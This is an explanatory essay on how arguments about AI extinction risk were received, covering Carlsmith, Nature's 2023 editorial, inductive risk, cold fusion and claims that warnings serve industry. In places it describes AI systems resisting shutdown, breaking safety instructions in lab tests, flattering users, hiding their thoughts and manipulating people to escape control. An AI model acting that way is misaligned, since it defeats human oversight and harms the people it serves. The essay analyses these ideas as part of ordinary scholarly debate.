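# How arguments about AI extinction risk have been received by academics and policymakers, and whether their advocacy shapes research

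## The extinction argument and what "neutral" could mean

The extinction argument is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk serious enough to act on now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists had debated the idea for years before governments took it up in 2023. Critics object that it draws attention away from the bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and loss of jobs that AI already causes. Some observers regard the argument as a scientific warning that officials should weigh like any other, while others think its advocates are running a well-funded campaign that has changed what academics study and publish.

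### The argument and its parties

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a detailed version while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the rivalry between the United States and China. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion.
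2. The goals of these systems may differ from the ones their developers meant to give them. In training, developers reward what a system does, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour.
3. Systems with the wrong goals may resist correction. Whatever the goal, a system has a better chance of reaching it if it keeps running and gains resources, which gives a capable system reason to evade shutdown.
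4. Competition weakens caution. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, points out. States that fear falling behind face a similar pressure.
5. The loss would be permanent. People could not take power back from systems far more capable than themselves.

Carlsmith's list has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of the six probabilities. If each were 60% likely, the overall probability would be below 5%. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10%.

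Versions of the argument differ in how much weight they put on an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design until it far outstrips people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes this possibility in its account of the argument, while Carlsmith puts less weight on it. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate route to disaster, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but they find that AI with misaligned goals is the more prominent worry in the literature. Proponents used to support that worry mainly with thought experiments, but they can now also cite observed behaviour. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mentions laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid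 being shut down. The report also covers deepfake abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that told users what they wanted to hear.

Academics such as Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton make the argument, as do AI company leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and campaign groups. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement on extinction. Philanthropic funders support some of this work, and many of them are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. These categories overlap. Carlsmith wrote his analysis while working for a funder, and Risto Uuk, one of the academics who assessed the critics' arguments with Swoboda, works at the Future of Life Institute.

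Critics object to the extinction argument for different reasons. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, considers the scenario very unlikely. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, considers it a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the case of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that the claim is untestable and also contradictory, since the machines would have to be clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, takes a milder position. It accepts that the problem must be faced eventually but ranks it below more urgent ones. That ranking relied on the judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Fifteen months later, Rendall and colleagues pointed to the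 crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering, so this reason for the ranking is now weaker.

### Two research communities

Much of the quarrel is between researchers in AI safety and researchers in AI ethics. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm, including but not limited to extinction. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI, and it mostly concerns present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety tradition to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people, and to a later technical agenda on problems such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward. It traces the ethics tradition to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system is harmful, safety researchers tend to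 look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served.

The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% stayed within one community. That figure may overstate the divide, since their keyword method also classed 51% of researchers with two or more papers as mixed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers, excluding 19 without an available full text, engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, and only 32 papers were attempts to discredit the other side. Disengagement isn't necessarily hostile, since a paper on a narrow technical method has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field, but it means that most researchers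 in either community publish without having to answer the other's objections.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also publish in different places. AI ethics has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own since 2018, while AI safety has none devoted exclusively to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the newest AI safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

The kinds of text in this debate differ in authority. Outside specialists have reviewed a peer-reviewed article and could demand changes or advise rejection, which filters out many errors but doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true. A preprint is a paper its authors post online before peer review or without it, and its quality can be anything from excellent to worthless. An editorial gives the opinion of a journal's editors. It is usually unsigned and not reviewed by outside specialists, yet readers may give it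 the same prestige as the research papers published beside it. A commentary gives the opinion of named writers chosen by the editors, and is only sometimes reviewed. The June 2023 call in *Nature* to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" was an editorial, so it wasn't based on a study as a research article is. Carlsmith's analysis circulated as a preprint. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the critics have argued mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. A survey of only peer-reviewed articles would therefore miss a good part of both sides.

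### Three meanings of "neutral"

To ask whether the extinction argument is a neutral input to policy is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

"Neutral" could mean that the conclusion rests on no value judgement. Anyone with the same evidence would then have to accept it, whatever they cared about.

"Neutral" could also mean that the sponsors have no stake in the conclusion. In this respect, the two sides look more alike than either tends to admit. Uuk's employer campaigns on existential risk. Brookings discloses that Meta, which builds AI models, is an unrestricted donor, and says that donations did not influence the piece. A stake is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the work is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* cites the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, who defines preference bias as breaking the research community's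 usual standards in order to reach a particular result. By that definition, a list of grants is not enough to show bias without evidence that the research broke those standards.

In the remaining sense of "neutral", promoting the argument is neutral if academics go on studying what they would have studied anyway. Hardly any well-funded cause could meet that standard. Philosophers of science almost all accept that funders influence the choice of research problems, and Douglas, in *Values in Science*, calls the influence of values on that choice uncontroversial. Evidence that money moved researchers towards extinction risk would therefore not be evidence of misconduct, but it would still matter to a government that mistook the resulting papers for a judgement the field had reached on its own.

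Work can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. A scientist with nothing to gain can issue a warning that redirects a whole discipline, and a company can pay for a study that turns out to be right. The senses resemble the philosopher Hugh Lacey's distinction, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between the impartiality, neutrality and autonomy of science. But Lacey was describing how scientists ought to work, and his scheme has no separate category for sponsors' interests.

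### Inductive risk

Claims about grave risks always rest on a value judgement, so they cannot be neutral in the sense of being free of one. The reasoning goes back to Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had needed it to be, before the first atomic detonation, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form at all.

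Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a claim that is false (a false positive) or rejecting one that is true (a false negative). In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas contrasts how two institutions handle these errors. An emergency room tests many healthy people to avoid sending home anyone who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because it tries hard not to convict the innocent. Both are careful with evidence, but they set different thresholds for it because each tries hardest to avoid a different error.

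Suppose a false alarm does harm C, a missed danger does harm L, correct decisions do no harm, and acting on the warning averts the danger. Acting then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of the danger exceeds C / (C + L). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the danger is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5%, which was Carlsmith's first estimate of the probability. Two people can therefore accept his estimate and still disagree about whether to act. They can't determine the ratio of L to C by experiment, because it depends on how much they value the future that would be lost and what they would give up in medicine, income or liberty to protect it.

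Values can influence research well before its final conclusion. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Some slides were borderline, and calling too many of them cancerous leads to needless regulation, while calling too few cancerous leads to weak protection. One of the re-evaluations was sponsored by industry and was then used to loosen water-quality standards in Maine. AI researchers face a similar choice when a model breaks a rule during a test, because they must decide whether to record it as resistance to control or as a misunderstanding of the instructions.

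Not everyone accepts Rudner's conclusion. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Isaac Levi argued that a profession's shared standards of inference leave the individual scientist no room for ethical choice. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment, in which the assessor aims only to describe reality accurately and values enter later, through a structured analysis of the decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but repairs it for scientists who advise governments.

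This disagreement matters less to the extinction argument than one might expect. Even if Jeffrey and MacGillivray are right that an expert could provide a probability free of all values, the argument's conclusion is that the risk is serious enough to act on now. That doesn't follow from a probability alone. It also requires a value judgement about the consequences of acting and of not acting, which the policymaker would then make instead of the scientist.

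Anyone who says that governments can ignore the risk also needs a threshold, and has decided that the evidence falls below it. Andreessen's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof is the standard of the criminal court, which tolerates false negatives. One can defend it by arguing, for instance, that heavy regulation would be expensive and the alarm is probably false, but it is still a choice about which error to risk. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) used Douglas's contrast to make this point against *Nature*. The emergency room's standard is not automatically right either. Emergency rooms can tolerate false positives because blood tests are cheap, but people disagree about how much harm a false alarm about AI would do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policy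 and waiting may leave society exposed, and it does not say which error is worse.

Under inductive risk, the severity of an outcome can justify taking precautions on less evidence, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely. Douglas insists that values and evidence are distinct, and that a claim still needs solid support. It is therefore a mistake for advocates to treat the size of a catastrophe as proof that it is coming, or for critics to treat the advocates' funding as proof that it is not.

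If the warning and its dismissal both contain value judgements, finding one in the other side's case settles little. The live disagreements are about what happened. One account is that journals and academics wrongly dismissed a serious warning. Another is that the argument serves the AI industry, and a third is that an organised community shapes the research. The fourth is that the parties differ mainly over framing, meaning what to put first and in what words. These accounts differ on whether academics received the argument slowly or with hostility, whether talk of extinction takes attention or money away from present harms, what AI researchers believe about the risk, and how the argument reached policymakers.

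## The view that a serious warning was wrongly dismissed

People who hold this view think that credible scientists raised an alarm, that influential institutions dismissed it without examining it, and that this was reckless given the size of the possible loss. They need not believe that AI will probably kill everyone. Price and Connelly made this argument in July 2023, in their reply to *Nature*. The two sides largely addressed different questions, as the journal's editors wrote about the effects of talking about extinction, while their critics wrote about what it takes to rule extinction out.

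### The editorial

*Nature*'s editors wrote in June 2023 that many AI researchers and ethicists had told them they were frustrated by talk of doomsday. The editors shared this frustration and gave two reasons. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, later republished the passage.

One reason was that if governments come to see AI as an all-powerful machine, each will want to develop it in order to control it and benefit from it. Technology companies gain from this because it encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulating them. The editors added that a race to build AI weapons had already begun and could itself end in catastrophe.

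The editors also argued that talk of extinction lets a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation while other communities are left out. They quoted Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, who said that open letters from industry leaders were limiting who counts as an expert. The editors wanted the British government to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from the communities most exposed to those harms, to its upcoming summit.

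Neither reason bears on how likely extinction is, so both could be sound even if the danger were great. But the editors closed by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which implies that extinction is not an actual risk. The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Nature on AGI risk*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that they had dismissed the concern without engaging with it. Cowen, a critic of the extinction argument, added that its proponents would have to publish peer-reviewed papers with formal models, instead of blog posts and six-hour podcasts, to persuade scientists of such a radical conclusion.

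### The reply

The philosopher Huw Price had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and had been its academic director. The historian Matthew Connelly was directing it at the time. They disclosed their posts in a footnote and thanked Martin Rees, another co-founder, for his comments. They had a stake in the answer because CSER exists to study the kind of risk that *Nature* had told people to stop discussing. However, their argument uses no private data, and anyone can check its steps.

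Price and Connelly begin by rejecting the choice between present and future risks. Algorithms designed to addict people to their devices may be worsening a mental health crisis, they write, and a society in that state will cope less well with every other threat. Only people who follow the latest advances will notice some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction. The two subjects are therefore connected, but Price (2024) concedes in *Big bang, low bar*, a peer-reviewed article that grew out of the reply, that finite time and money still force choices.

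Price and Connelly's main argument applies inductive risk to a journal. The more disastrous a failure would be, they say, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In aviation and medicine, institutions enforce this rule with checklists and triage. No institution did this for AI in 2023, so they argue that the duty fell on whoever could influence the discussion, including *Nature*, as the leading scientific journal. As rules of thumb for unfamiliar risks, they suggest listening to the experts, expecting unwelcome advice, and remembering that people with interests at stake have a motive to attack whoever gives the warning.

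Finally, they argue that *Nature* lacked the expertise to exclude the risk. Some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concern, and the editors had assembled no comparable group to support the opposite case. Price and Connelly say they take no side on whether the danger is real. They claim only that dismissing it requires more confidence than anyone had, and they urged the editors to reconsider. *Nature* published their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), that October, though a letter carries less weight than an editorial.

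### Challenger and the airliners

The reply relies on the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. NASA officials objected, one asking whether he was supposed to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put it at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher.

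Price and Connelly admit that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has built the systems that the extinction argument is about. The comparison has two other weaknesses. Boisjoly was asking for a delay until the weather improved, which was a small sacrifice, while many people who warn about AI ask for far more. His warning also came true, and a fair test of how much to trust warnings would include those that did not, which people seldom remember.

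The reply bases its standard of acceptable risk on commercial aviation. The authors assume about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That is one accident in roughly 12 million flights, which they round to 1 in 10 million, making their standard slightly more lenient. They call it a very crude upper bound on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could end the species.

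The unit is a bigger problem than the rounding. Airlines run their risk once per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each year of AI development, the total risk over a century would be about 1 in 100,000, the same figure NASA's managers had claimed for one launch. If it applied to each new model, the total would depend on how many models companies released. The benchmark conveys that society demands very high safety where many lives are at stake, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular AI system is safe enough.

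### When a warning can be ignored

Price and Connelly state their rule in words, and they mention only the probability and the size of the disaster. A decision also depends on what it costs to heed the warning. Let p be the probability that the warning is right, L the loss that heeding it would avert, and C the cost of heeding it. Heeding the warning saves p × L on average, so it makes sense to ignore it only if

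p × L < C, which is the same as p < C / L.

(The threshold for acting given earlier was C / (C + L), because there the cost fell only on false alarms. Here people pay C even when the warning is right. The two thresholds are almost equal when C is much smaller than L.)

Suppose L is the eight billion lives that Price and Connelly compare with the seven lost on *Challenger*, and the harm done by a response is also measured in lives, which is crude but convenient. The smallest harm below might represent a research programme whose budget could have saved people elsewhere, the middle one a delay to new medicines, and the largest giving up advanced AI altogether. These are illustrations, not estimates. The last column assumes the response has only a one-in-ten chance of averting the disaster, which reduces L to 800 million.

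| Cost of heeding the warning | Ignore it if p is below (response sure to work) | Ignore it if p is below (one-in-ten chance of working) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 lives | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8 million lives | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.6 billion lives | 20% | Always: no probability is high enough |

The rule strongly supports Price and Connelly on responses that demand little. Even if Carlsmith's first estimate of 5% was a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, which still exceeds both thresholds in the top row. Closing the discussion altogether would require an even lower estimate. The rule gives no such support for the most demanding response, giving up AI. Carlsmith's 5% falls short of the 20% threshold even if giving up AI were certain to work. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, even certainty of disaster would not justify it.

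The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses the same reasoning to make a modest request. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save about 800,000. It is also hard to know whether mathematicians could reduce the probability by that much, or at all. Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, though he says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the danger.

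### Where the reply falls short

A rule that multiplies probability by stakes can be exploited. Suppose a stranger announces that switching on a new telescope will end the world, and you give this a chance of one in a billion. The expected loss is eight lives, so under the rule you should cancel the telescope if doing so would lose fewer than eight lives. If the stranger adds that ten trillion people would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected loss rises to 10,000 lives, although the evidence is no better. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price and Connelly's own example leads to a similar problem. If a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing seven astronauts were acceptable, the same number of expected deaths would limit the acceptable risk of killing eight billion people to about 1 in 114 trillion, and nobody can estimate a probability that small for a new technology.

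The rule should therefore require some evidence for a warning before the stakes count. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, an article on risks from physics research, sensibly proposes that before large expected losses sway a decision, we should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and have looked for other hypotheses with equally large expected losses. For example, a second stranger might warn that without the telescope we will miss an approaching asteroid.

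Price answers in the 2024 article that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. He adds that relying on expert judgement instead of statistics is normal in risk management, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair answer to the charge of mugging, but it changes the basis of the argument. If the probability is 5% or 10%, there is little need for a principle about very unlikely disasters. The case then depends on whether the people who give those figures are reliable judges of the risk, which is the point in dispute. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, and asks readers to be sceptical of the dismissive ones because the harm would be so much greater if they were wrong. That is a good reason to keep the question open, but it is not evidence about which group of experts forecasts better.

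False alarms also do harm, which the reply hardly mentions. The omission matters because the editorial was largely about such harm. If talk of extinction speeds up an arms race, the rule should count that against responding to the warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that it raises by one percentage point the chance of a war that kills 80 million people. Even the cheapest response in the table would then carry an additional 800,000 expected deaths, and the threshold for ignoring the warning would rise from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Carlsmith's 5% would still be far above the threshold, but the sceptic's 1 in 20,000 would now be below it. The warning might also have the opposite effect, by frightening rivals into slowing down together. Price and Connelly don't discuss either possibility.

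Price quotes the editors' line about investment and regulation in his 2024 article, but he treats it as an attack on the motives of the scientists involved. He is partly right, because the editorial also compared the talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, which suggests deliberate misdirection. But the point about investment concerns consequences, and even a completely sincere warning could attract investors. To answer the editors, Price would have needed evidence about how scientists' warnings of extinction affect investment, regulation and rivalry between states. Experiments on whether such warnings distract the public address a related question but don't answer this one.

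Price and Connelly also leave the complaint about who dominates the debate largely unanswered. They advise listening to experts, as far as they can be identified, and their examples are leading AI scientists. Kak had objected that the open letters were determining who counts as an expert. A machine learning specialist may be the right person to ask whether a system could evade control, but has no special knowledge of how governments will respond to a warning that it could.

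### The reputation trap

Price had formed his opinion of *Nature* before the journal wrote about doomsday. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) explains why he thinks scientists dismiss some claims too quickly. His main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can occur at or near room temperature. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had found signs of it in palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and within months the subject was disreputable.

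Price calls what followed a "reputation trap". A scientist who looks at the topic with an open mind loses standing, so few do. When somebody reports a positive result, others ignore it because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, on the grounds that attempts to replicate it failed decades ago. Price objects that a failed replication can justify only a provisional verdict. He argues that the reasoning is circular and that the fear of looking foolish stops people from noticing. This usually does little harm because good ideas win eventually, but for a catastrophic risk that might be too late.

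Price connects the trap to the founding of CSER. In 2012 he told Rees that some of the subjects they wanted the centre to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. They decided to make the centre a "reputational counterweight", using the prestige of Cambridge and of the centre's distinguished supporters to make the study of neglected risks more respectable. By Price's own account, the founders set out to change what scientists would consider worth studying, so they were not neutral about research agendas. Price would reply that the earlier agenda wasn't neutral either, if scientists were avoiding a subject to protect their reputations rather than because of the evidence.

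Price had also already accused *Nature* of the fault that he and Connelly found in 2023. The journal became a centre of scepticism about cold fusion, and in March 1990 its editor, John Maddox, wrote a farewell to the subject that his headline called "not fond". Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) repeat the charge in *Gatekeeping*, arguing that *Nature*'s coverage in those years ignored what would be lost by wrongly excluding a possible source of cheap, clean energy. The 2023 reply takes its opening sentence about safety, "from aviation to zoo-keeping", from an essay that Price wrote for cold fusion's thirtieth anniversary.

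Evidence is mixed on whether cold fusion is a good example. Much of the excitement in Price's 2015 essay on the trap was about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. By 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty. That year, researchers funded by Google reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion, although they thought the original dismissal had perhaps been premature. The field has since received government grants in the United States and Europe, as Messinger and colleagues note. They describe their history as "partial", meaning both incomplete and not impartial, since some of them work in the field.

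Scientists also had reasons to doubt cold fusion that were unrelated to reputation. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a critic's blog post answering Price, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that the process should produce. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether scientists shun a topic for good or bad reasons, so a reputation trap does not show that the shunned claim deserves belief. Price reports that many of his critics accepted his principle about unlikely but important possibilities, yet thought the probability of cold fusion was far below the 5% he proposed as a threshold for attention. In his 2015 essay, he judged that a false positive would waste only a little time and money. This is plausible for a few laboratory experiments, but much less so for a halt to AI development.

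The extinction argument was also probably no longer in such a trap by 2023. At a CSER workshop in 2017, AI risk researchers were among those who described damage to their reputations, which is some evidence that the trap existed earlier. But the case against *Nature* depends on the warning coming from famous people. Price stresses that they are not fringe figures and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Russell could discuss the subject openly, and it was on the agenda in the White House and Downing Street, so it was not untouchable. People also avoid the subject for reasons other than reputation. Gowers says that he resisted reading about extinction risk because he feared it would burden him with moral responsibilities.

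Even so, the history of cold fusion suggests that exclusion can harm a field. The physicist David Goodstein, whom Messinger and colleagues quote, observed in 1994 that journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the work missed the criticism it needed. The researchers felt under siege and avoided criticising one another, and crackpots flourished. If the extinction argument is weak, the peer-reviewed work Cowen demands would do more to expose the weakness than telling its proponents to be quiet.

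### Irving's case for acting now

By 2026 some proponents had moved from asking for attention to asking for a halt. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist at Resolution. He expects actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, a system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning with other AI agents. Irving thinks these are very close to the abilities that companies deliberately train for.

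Irving uses his figure, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that several fundamental debates about AI remain open. He believes that researchers will not settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now. Price and Connelly had objected to a journal closing the question, and Irving argues that governments should act while it is still open.

The decision rule can give the same answer for very different probabilities, so he may not need a precise estimate. Suppose a pause has a one-in-ten chance of averting the disaster. It would save 400 million expected lives at his estimate of 50%, and 40 million at Carlsmith's original 5%. A pause that caused 8 million deaths would be worthwhile on either estimate, and one that caused 1.6 billion would not be on either. The choice between 5% and 50% matters only if a pause would cause between 40 million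 and 400 million deaths. Outside that range, people who disagree about the probability would do better to ask whether a pause would work and how many deaths it would cause.

He is also right that waiting for better evidence is useful only if the evidence arrives while there is still a choice to make. But a probability near 50% can reflect either strong evidence of danger or an inability to tell, and unresolved debates alone don't establish the minimum probability needed to distinguish the argument from Pascal's mugging. A pause justified by open questions also needs some way to end. If research during the pause can answer those questions, the technology is only delayed, but otherwise the pause could last indefinitely, and the loss would approach that of giving up the technology.

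Some people think this cost would be enormous. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on a long AI winter, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post is one person's opinion, but it identifies the figure most needed for Irving's case, which is the size of this cost.

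Other replies to such warnings still focus on their effects and the motives behind them. A month before Irving's essay, the Anthropic researcher Hubinger wrote that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw this as a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before the company was due to go public. The science writer and former *Nature* editor Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

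## The view that the argument serves the AI industry

Ball's charge that the industry imposed the story of extinction is one version of a wider view that the warning benefits the companies that build AI. Some who hold this view accuse company leaders of frightening the public on purpose. A stronger version holds that the companies may gain money and influence from the warning even if everyone who gives it is sincere.

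### How a warning could pay

The proposed mechanism has four links, and the first is advertising. A system that could outwit every government could presumably also handle ordinary business tasks such as accounting, so a developer who calls its next model dangerous is also calling it powerful. Buyers discount ordinary boasts, but a warning is easier to believe because it sounds like an admission against the speaker's interest. Critics can spread the same impression. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and even inflates it. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the term to the 2023 letter asking for a pause, because much of the Western press repeated the letter's dramatic claims uncritically.

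*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) suggests that the more powerful a technology appears, the more money investors are likely to provide to bring it safely to market. *Nature*'s editors had made a similar point about governments.

The warning also makes the companies' employees the obvious experts to consult, if the danger lies in systems that only a few companies can build. Ball complains that when two Anthropic researchers, one of whom was just leaving the company, spoke of extinction in 2026, hardly anyone examined where the claims came from, and that people assumed those who make the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Westerstrand and colleagues make a similar point by citing the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970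 that running a company does not make anyone an expert on public matters.

Finally, regulation shifts from present conduct to future systems. Rules for a superintelligent machine cost a company little until somebody builds one, but strictly enforcing privacy or copyright law would affect the products it sells today. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the largest firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. The public also comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse, an effect the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "epistemic extortion". Bareis and Ackerl add that the effects may be hard to undo because policies built around catastrophic AI create political lock-in.

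These benefits don't all depend on one another. A company could gain influence over regulators even if the warning attracted no investors.

### Limited attention and rules for future systems

The fullest defence of the link to regulation is *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that the magazine *Noema* published in 2023. They argue that because attention and money are finite, making extinction a global priority must take some of both away from work on surveillance, biased decisions, workers' livelihoods and other documented problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. The essay compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a known existential risk on which societies spend relatively little because it is improbable.

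The essay is most persuasive when it names a policy that would help with one kind of risk and hurt with another. A government that fears an uncontrollable system may restrict the open release of AI models and their training data, which could make it harder to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. The essay acknowledges that this conflict doesn't always arise. Keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, for example, makes sense on either view. The essay also considers some research on extinction worthwhile, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems.

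Other parts of the essay are weaker. Richards and colleagues liken the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely. But nobody has to treat extinction as an infinite loss, and the objection, as with Pascal's mugging, works only if the probability is very low. They argue that it is, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, which would give a superintelligence cause to preserve humanity, and because people would pass many checkpoints before automating the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could obtain resources by trading in financial markets or manipulating people, which makes any checkpoint after its creation unreliable.

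The paper also asked why researchers don't stop all AI research if the danger is plausible. It suggested that most would probably refuse, and took this as a sign that they privately consider extinction a distant possibility. That inference looks weaker now that Irving and others want a pause.

Three of the essay's authors are academics in Montreal, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. It would be odd for him to argue against talk of extinction if it plainly helped Google, but the company may have more to lose from the nuclear-style controls the essay opposes than to gain from hype. Since self-interest could explain either position, his job tells us little about whether the essay is right.

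### Testing for sincerity

Westerstrand and colleagues go further than the *Noema* authors and ask whether the people who give the warning mean it. They take their test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished two ways of using speech. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and let the better argument win. In strategic action, they try to get their way by other means, such as bargaining, hidden agendas or the use of authority. Communicative speech has to meet three conditions:

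- **Truth:** what the statement takes for granted fits the facts as speaker and listener share them.
- **Truthfulness:** the speaker means it.
- **Rightness:** the statement respects the norms that apply to the situation.

A listener may reject a statement as strategic if it fails any of these three tests. The paper applies them to the claim that machines more intelligent than people are possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause extinction if nobody controls them, and finds that the claim fails all three, at least in part.

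On whether the argument is true, they infer from the work of Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker that engineers have little hope of building intelligence by imitating the brain's mechanics. Bennett and Hacker accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", crediting a part with what belongs only to the whole. In their view, thinking and understanding belong to people rather than to their brains. Even if the inference is right about understanding, it doesn't address the argument that Carlsmith and others make, which requires only a system that outperforms people at tasks such as hacking and planning. A chess program already beats every grandmaster without understanding anything in Bennett and Hacker's sense.

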